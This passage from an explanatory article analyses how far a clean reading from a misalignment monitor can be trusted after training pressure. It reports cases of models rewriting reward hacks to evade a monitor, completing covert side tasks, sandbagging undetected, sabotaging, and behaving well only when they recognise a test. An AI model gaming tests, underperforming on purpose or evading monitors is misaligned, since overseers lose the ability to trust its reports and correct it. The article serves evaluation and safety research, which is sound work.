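That 3% is the chance that the models had worrying thoughts and that the grading kept them from expressing those thoughts. It cannot be added directly to the miss rate, because *b* applies only to misaligned models. If there was a 10% chance that the models had such thoughts, the 3% corresponds to a 30% chance that models with such thoughts would not express them because of the grading.

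How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood says the post looks very reasonable if the reader assumes that unstated facts favour its conclusion, and somewhat worse if the reader ignores claims made without supporting data. Redwood calls it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

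### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to predict which response people would prefer. The error was limited to three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

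The 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% measure how often a grader could see the reasoning, not how strongly the grader responded to it. If reward code receives the reasoning but ignores it, there is no pressure, whatever the percentage. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The company concluded that this and other process errors did not pose significant safety risks at the model's level of capability, but that more capable models would require more rigour.

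That conclusion is easier to defend because Anthropic's safety argument requires only a weak assumption about the chain of thought. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and says that monitoring the reasoning is not a reliable way to detect attempted harm in general. It claims only that if Mythos Preview does not write about a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. One test replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is evidence against a private code in the wording of its reasoning on such problems, but the test could not show whether the model leaves things out.

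Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable increase in the model's control over its reasoning. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase may have nothing to do with the training error. Separating the two explanations would require a version trained without the error.

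Anthropic relies more on an outer layer of oversight, which includes monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after deployment. It does not train models against these detectors and treats them as a held-out test set. To test one of them under pressure, the company ran a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them less conspicuous. None fell below the threshold for a severe alarm after a single attempt, but about 40% did when Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and feedback from the monitor.

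If the rewritten hacks were typical of those the monitor had caught, the miss rate rose from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46. Even with no false alarms, the value of a clean reading would fall from 3.3 bits to 1.1. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train on the monitor. But it also says it tries to keep reasoning out of the reward, and it failed to do so in 8% of episodes.

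### Redwood's criticism of the process

Redwood Research counts three cases in which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to oversight during training. Before the 8% error was discovered, Anthropic had already found another fault in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 fault, and that similar failures could be fatal with more powerful models.

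Redwood speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel, any of which could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of examples exposed the reasoning, such a sample would miss the fault about once in 4,000 attempts (0.92^100). If 0.01% did, it would miss the fault 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 30,000 examples. Redwood therefore proposes concentrating some checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

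An automated test would show at larger scale whether the reward responds to the reasoning. A developer changes only the reasoning in a sample of trajectories and checks whether the reward changes by more than it does when the same transcript is scored twice. Keeping the grader's prompt fixed avoids the disagreement between prompts that limited OpenAI's comparison. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% fault should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most such faults before training would take a couple of person-weeks.

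Redwood Research doesn't regard these incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic wasn't relying much on the chain of thought. In the same post, it congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI's scan later found otherwise. OpenAI's models had seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, but that wasn't enough to show how OpenAI had trained them.

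Accidental grading may not be the main source of pressure at either company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of other parts of their training. He suspects feedback spillover, in which grading the answers also changes the reasoning, because the models don't distinguish sharply between the two. Anthropic also says that, early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. An evaluator who assumed no pressure in the other 92% of episodes would miss both effects.

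### Records that made an estimate possible

OpenAI could investigate training from months earlier because it had kept records as well as the final model. The table lists the records used in each step of the investigation and what a developer could not have done without them.

| Record | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| The input each grader received | Finding out that graders had seen the reasoning |
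| Which grader scored which trajectories | Counting the exposure: 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 8% for Mythos Preview |
| The grader, with transcripts from training | Scoring responses again without the reasoning |
| Saved versions of the model from the affected stages | Measuring monitorability as training proceeded |
| The data and settings of the whole run | Training GPT-5.4 Instant again |
| The total amount of reinforcement learning | Comparing the pressure with published experiments, which only OpenAI can do |

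The record of where the exposure occurred could also allow a comparison between affected and unaffected tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's post wondered whether Anthropic's models now control their reasoning differently in the three affected kinds of task than in software engineering, which was not affected. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the fairest test would be whether the gap is wider than in an earlier model without the fault. If the effect had spread to every kind of task, though, this comparison would not detect it.

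### Practice in late 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation during training, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines do not show that every grader in a particular run followed them, since they are only recommendations. By November, OpenAI was also evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

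Anthropic said in April that its policy was not to train against any monitor that reads reasoning or activations. It listed two exceptions for Mythos Preview, the 8% fault and some training data from earlier models' transcripts that had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. The second exception was deliberate.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. It will have access to training data, saved versions of models and records of interventions in training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement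 falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, although Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

Monitorability has fallen even with graders kept away from the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

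Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that controllability, the rate at which models followed instructions to change their reasoning, rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in Astra on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. These figures measure what a model can do when told to, so they can't be converted into a miss rate for a model that receives no such instruction. But they make it unsafe to assume that a miss rate measured on GPT-5.5 Thinking still holds for Astra. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have had nothing to flag. Reports of a clean reading should therefore state how much reasoning was available to the monitor.

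Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Fewer flags could mean that Astra is better aligned or that it is harder for monitors to read. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the alignment results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

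OpenAI has since looked for the causes of such changes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reported that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better after their initial training or have certain architectures. It also reported that reinforcement learning and training on data from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. An earlier study described by The Decoder had found that one type of reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold, so whether reinforcement learning increases or reduces control seems to depend on the type of training. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

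## Computing the value of a pass when the loss is uncertain

Evaluators can often find out that a detector influenced a model's training without knowing whether the model learned to evade it. They can still calculate what a pass is worth by assigning a probability to evasion. The probability model below extends MacDermott's example. Both the model and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published study, although statisticians have analysed other tests that fail in a similar way.

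Let *e* be the probability that a misaligned model produced by the training in question evades the detector completely, so that it always gets a clean reading. A misaligned model that has not learned to do this still passes at the original miss rate, *b*. The overall chance that a misaligned model passes is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is

*a* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

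### One assessment from prior to posterior

Suppose the base rate is 10%, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.1, and the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a misaligned model from this training would evade the detector. Among 1,000 such models, the expected counts are these:

| | Clean reading | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned, does not evade | 63 | 567 | 630 |
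| Misaligned, evades | 270 | 0 | 270 |

Of the 423 models that pass, 90 are aligned, or 21%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.37, or 2.43, which raises the odds of alignment from 1:9 to about 0.27:1. A pass is worth 1.28 bits. Without optimization pressure, it would have been worth 3.17 bits and raised the probability of alignment to 50%. The 10% prior has to be the base rate of alignment for the training that the developer actually used, since training on the detector can change that rate.

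The pass also raises the probability that the model is evading the detector, from 27% to 64%. If *e* is 1, every misaligned model passes, but 10% of aligned models still raise a false alarm. The ratio is then 0.9, and a pass lowers the probability of alignment from 10% to 9.1%.

The 30% could mean that 30% of misaligned models from this training learn to evade the detector, or that there is a 30% chance that all of them do and a 70% chance that none do. Both give the same answer for one reading of one model, but the evaluator has to average the probability that a misaligned model passes, not the likelihood ratio. In the all-or-none case, the ratio is 0.9 if the models evade the detector and 9 if they don't. The weighted average of these ratios is 6.57, which would give a 42% chance of alignment instead of the correct 21%. An evaluator who considers every value of *e* from 0 to 1 equally likely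 should use the average, 0.5. A pass is then worth 0.71 bits and raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 15%.

### Why a sharper detector does not help much

The likelihood ratio cannot exceed *a*/*e*, however small the miss rate *b* becomes. In the example, that limit is 3, which corresponds to a 25% chance of alignment. Before training, reducing the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would have raised the ratio from 9 to 90. With *e* at 0.3, the same reduction raises it only from 2.43 to 2.93. Reducing *e* from 0.3 to 0.1, with the miss rate still at 0.1, would raise it from 2.43 to 4.74.

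Repeating the reading has the same limit. If the errors are otherwise independent, a misaligned model gets *n* clean readings with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*ⁿ, which never falls below *e*. An aligned model gets them with probability *a*ⁿ, which falls as *n* grows because each reading could be a false alarm. The table gives the likelihood ratio when every reading is clean.

| Clean readings in a row | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.3 |
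|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 81 | 13.6 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 729 | 14.3 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 11.8 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 280 billion | 5.6 | 0.94 |

When *e* is 0.3, a second clean reading adds a little evidence of alignment, and a third cancels that gain. Twelve clean readings in a row are slight evidence of misalignment, because an aligned model would probably have triggered a false alarm by then.

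*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in other kinds of test, including police line-ups. In experiments it cites, witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and an innocent one would be picked an estimated 13% of the time. The paper then assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the third. The paper connects this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

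Their closest parallel to evasion comes from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so *k* repetitions should reduce the error to 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault could make the computer accept every number. If the probability of such a fault is *p*, the error is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − *p*) + *p*, which has the same form as the formula with *e*. They estimate *p* at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate that cryptographers aim for, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

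Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found a more extreme case in software testing. An expert starts out 99.6% confident that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After the system completes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 67%. The tests depend on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each result is correct, and the long run of successes raises the probability that the oracle is defective from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this result and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs.

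The ratio's fall in the table depends on the assumption that evading models never raise an alarm. If they instead raise alarms as often as aligned models do, the ratio rises with extra clean readings towards 1/*e*, or 3.3. An evaluator therefore shouldn't take an occasional alarm as a sign of honesty. Under either assumption, repeating the test can't rule out evasion.

The formula also treats *b* as fixed, but a model that reasons strategically might choose how often to misbehave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. A developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them reveals a deliberate security flaw. If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances, a clean result would reduce the odds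 of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognized every test could behave well until release, and the tests would not expose it. If there is even a 5% chance that a misaligned assistant can do this, the chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests is still about 1 in 21.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider the case where the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use. If it gains nothing from honest work, its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often and still pass 37% of the time. A pass would be no stronger evidence of alignment, but a misaligned assistant that passed would do less damage. Kovařík and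 colleagues warn against relying on such results where the real situation differs from the model, and the same warning applies to the formula with *e*.

### Bounding *e* with model organisms

To estimate *e*, an evaluator can train misaligned model organisms under the same pressure as the real model and count how many of those that stay misaligned evade the detector. The evaluator has to run the detector on each organism several times, because with a miss rate of 0.1, about five of 53 organisms would pass a single reading by chance. An organism that passes every time counts as an evader in the formula, whatever the reason.

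If none of *n* independent organisms evades the detector, the 95% upper bound on *e* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. Kaur recommends reporting such a bound for any test with no recorded failures.

| Organisms tested, none evading | Upper bound on *e* | Likelihood ratio at the bound | Probability of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.0 | 31% |
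| 53 | 5.5% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.1 | 44% |

Ten organisms with no evasions therefore support a ratio of only about 2.7, and a ratio of 6 requires about 53 organisms with no evasions. One evasion among ten would raise the upper bound to 39% and lower the ratio to about 2.

The upper bound is deliberately cautious. For a decision about a single model, the evaluator could instead use the average value of *e*, which is 1/12 by Laplace's rule after ten organisms without an evasion. The ratio is then 5.1, and a pass raises the probability of alignment to 36%, compared with 23% under the upper bound. The difference comes from the rule's assumption that all values of *e* were equally likely beforehand. Someone who expected evasion to be common would need a higher average, and reporting both figures shows how much the conclusion depends on that judgement.

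These bounds also show how much testing a very confident claim would require. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 171. Even if *b* were zero, *e* would have to be below 0.53%, and to show that at 95% confidence the evaluator would need to test about 568 organisms without seeing an evasion. If the starting probability is 50%, the required ratio is 19 and the number of organisms falls to 62.

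### When the organisms are easier to catch than the real model

All these figures assume that the real model is no more likely to evade the detector than the organisms are. This may not hold, partly because a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Kaur points out that a detection rate measured on a reference model then overstates how well the test works on the real one. If the real model is better than the organisms at recognizing a test, its *e* could be high even though no organism evaded the detector.

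The real model may also have a different kind of flaw. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that activation probes have succeeded in published work only when the model was lying, because they detect a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. A model that sincerely regarded its harmful goal as right might have no such conflict. It would then pass without having learned anything about the detector, and this would affect the likelihood ratio in the same way as learned evasion.

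*How to train your model organism* cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results on model organisms with the same flaw depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The real rate of evasion could therefore be lower or higher than the organisms' rate. Underestimating it is the more serious error. With *a* and *b* as before and a measured *e* of 0.1, the evaluator calculates a ratio of 4.7. If the true *e* is 0, the ratio is actually 9, and the evaluator may delay a good model. If the true *e* is 0.6, the ratio is only 1.4, and the evaluator may release a misaligned model because of a nearly worthless pass.

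An evaluator can include this doubt in *e*. Suppose 53 organisms show no evasion, which puts an upper bound of 5.5% on *e*, but there is a 20% chance that the organisms are unlike the real model and *e* is 80%. The combined *e* is 0.8 × 0.055 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.20. The likelihood ratio falls from 6.0 to 3.2, and the probability of alignment after a pass falls from 40% to 26%. Testing an unlimited number of organisms of the same kind without seeing an evasion would raise the ratio only to 3.7. Raising it further requires organisms that are more like the real model, or a greater variety of them.

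Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) reached the same conclusion about safety software for nuclear plants in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, and the tests represent real operation, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the engineer is only 99% sure that the tests are representative, and cautiously assumes that the claim is false whenever they aren't, the total doubt doubles from 1% to about 2%. More tests reduce the original 1%, but not the doubt about whether the tests are representative.

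### Adding a second detector

Suppose the evaluator runs a second detector with the same *a*, *b* and *e*, and the model passes both. If evading one detector makes a model no more likely to evade the other, the ratios multiply to 5.9. If the same models evade both, the combined ratio is 0.81/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 2.6, barely above the 2.43 for one detector.

Most cases will fall somewhere between these two. Let *c* be the probability that a misaligned model evades both detectors. If their other errors are independent, the ratio for two passes is

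*a*² / (*c* + 2(*e* − *c*)*b* + (1 − 2*e* + *c*)*b*²).

The three terms in the denominator cover models that evade both detectors, one of them, or neither. With *e* at 0.3, the results are as follows:

| Probability of evading both, *c* | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Probability of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model evades both) | 12.7 | 58% |
| 0.09 (independent) | 5.9 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 28% |
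| 0.3 (the same models evade both) | 2.6 | 23% |

Two passes can never be worth more than *a*²/*c*, so the second detector helps mainly by catching models that evade the first. If the second detector is held out, no model has learned to evade it, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the ratio is 21.9 and the probability of alignment is 71%. But training against one detector can weaken another, so the evaluator would have to measure the held-out detector's miss rate on organisms that evade the first.

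Independence can also matter more than accuracy. Suppose there are two candidates for the second detector. One misses only 1% of the misaligned models that don't evade it, but the models that evade the first detector evade it too. The other misses 40% of such models and has the same *e* of 0.3, but evading it is independent of evading the first. Two passes have a ratio of 2.7 with the more accurate detector and 3.8 with the less accurate one.

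Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar recommendation for research on alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and still 10% if they always coincide. They therefore think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. They compared seven techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these causes. Their analysis is theoretical and covers techniques for making models safe, not detectors, so it gives a reason for concern but no estimate of *c*.

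Even a rare shared failure can matter. Suppose a misaligned model evades each of two detectors independently 1% of the time, so that it evades both once in 10,000 cases. Adding a 0.5% chance that it learns something that defeats both at once makes joint evasion about 50 times as likely. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes this general point about protective barriers and notes that using different kinds of barrier supports independence but doesn't guarantee it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that multiplying probabilities to combine confidence in separate safety claims assumes that the claims are mutually independent.

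Bloomfield and Littlewood explain why that assumption is usually too generous. If engineers discover that one safety argument rests on a false assumption, they have reason to think that they understand the system poorly in general, and so to doubt the assumption behind the other argument. For the same reason, an evaluator who learns that a model has evaded one detector should raise the estimate of *e* for the rest. Engineers might design the second argument to avoid the weaknesses of the first, as in the top row of the table, but Bloomfield and Littlewood say that people are rightly suspicious of similar claims about the design of safety systems.

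In their example, a single argument provides 81% confidence in a safety claim. A second argument of the same strength raises this to 89.1% if the doubts about the two sets of assumptions are independent, and to 85.5% if they partly overlap. If the doubts overlap completely, the second argument adds nothing. Littlewood and Wright later gave an example in which testing and formal verification each leave 12% doubt alone. Together they leave 4.5%, which is more than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

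A model that recognizes tests could make many detectors fail together. Kaur argues that if the model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being evaluated, all the tests combined can reveal no more than that strategy does. Making the tests harder to recognize then matters more than adding a third or fourth detector.

### What to report beside a pass

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm. Anthropic's document on Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Because the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, readers could not work out how often an individual response was harmful. A passing result from a misalignment detector needs at least the following information:

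- the base rate assumed for the training that the developer used, and the reasons for it;
- *a* and *b* as measured before pressure, with the number and kind of models tested, the threshold, and whether a trial was a response or a whole model;
- how the detector's results reached the model, and how many models or versions the developer discarded;
- how many organisms kept their flaw after the same training, how many of them evaded the detector, the resulting upper bound on *e*, and any allowance for differences from the real model;
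- every reading taken with every detector, including alarms, and how many organisms evaded more than one detector;
- the likelihood ratio and posterior probability at both the expected value of *e* and its upper bound.

A pass should raise confidence that a model is aligned if aligned models from the same training pass more often than misaligned ones, that is, if *a* is greater than *e* + (1 − *e*)*b*. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, this holds when *e* is below 0.89, but the pass provides at least one bit of evidence only when *e* is below 0.39.

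A pass should leave confidence unchanged if aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, and should lower it if misaligned models pass more often. A long run of clean readings can also lower confidence, even when *e* is only 0.3.
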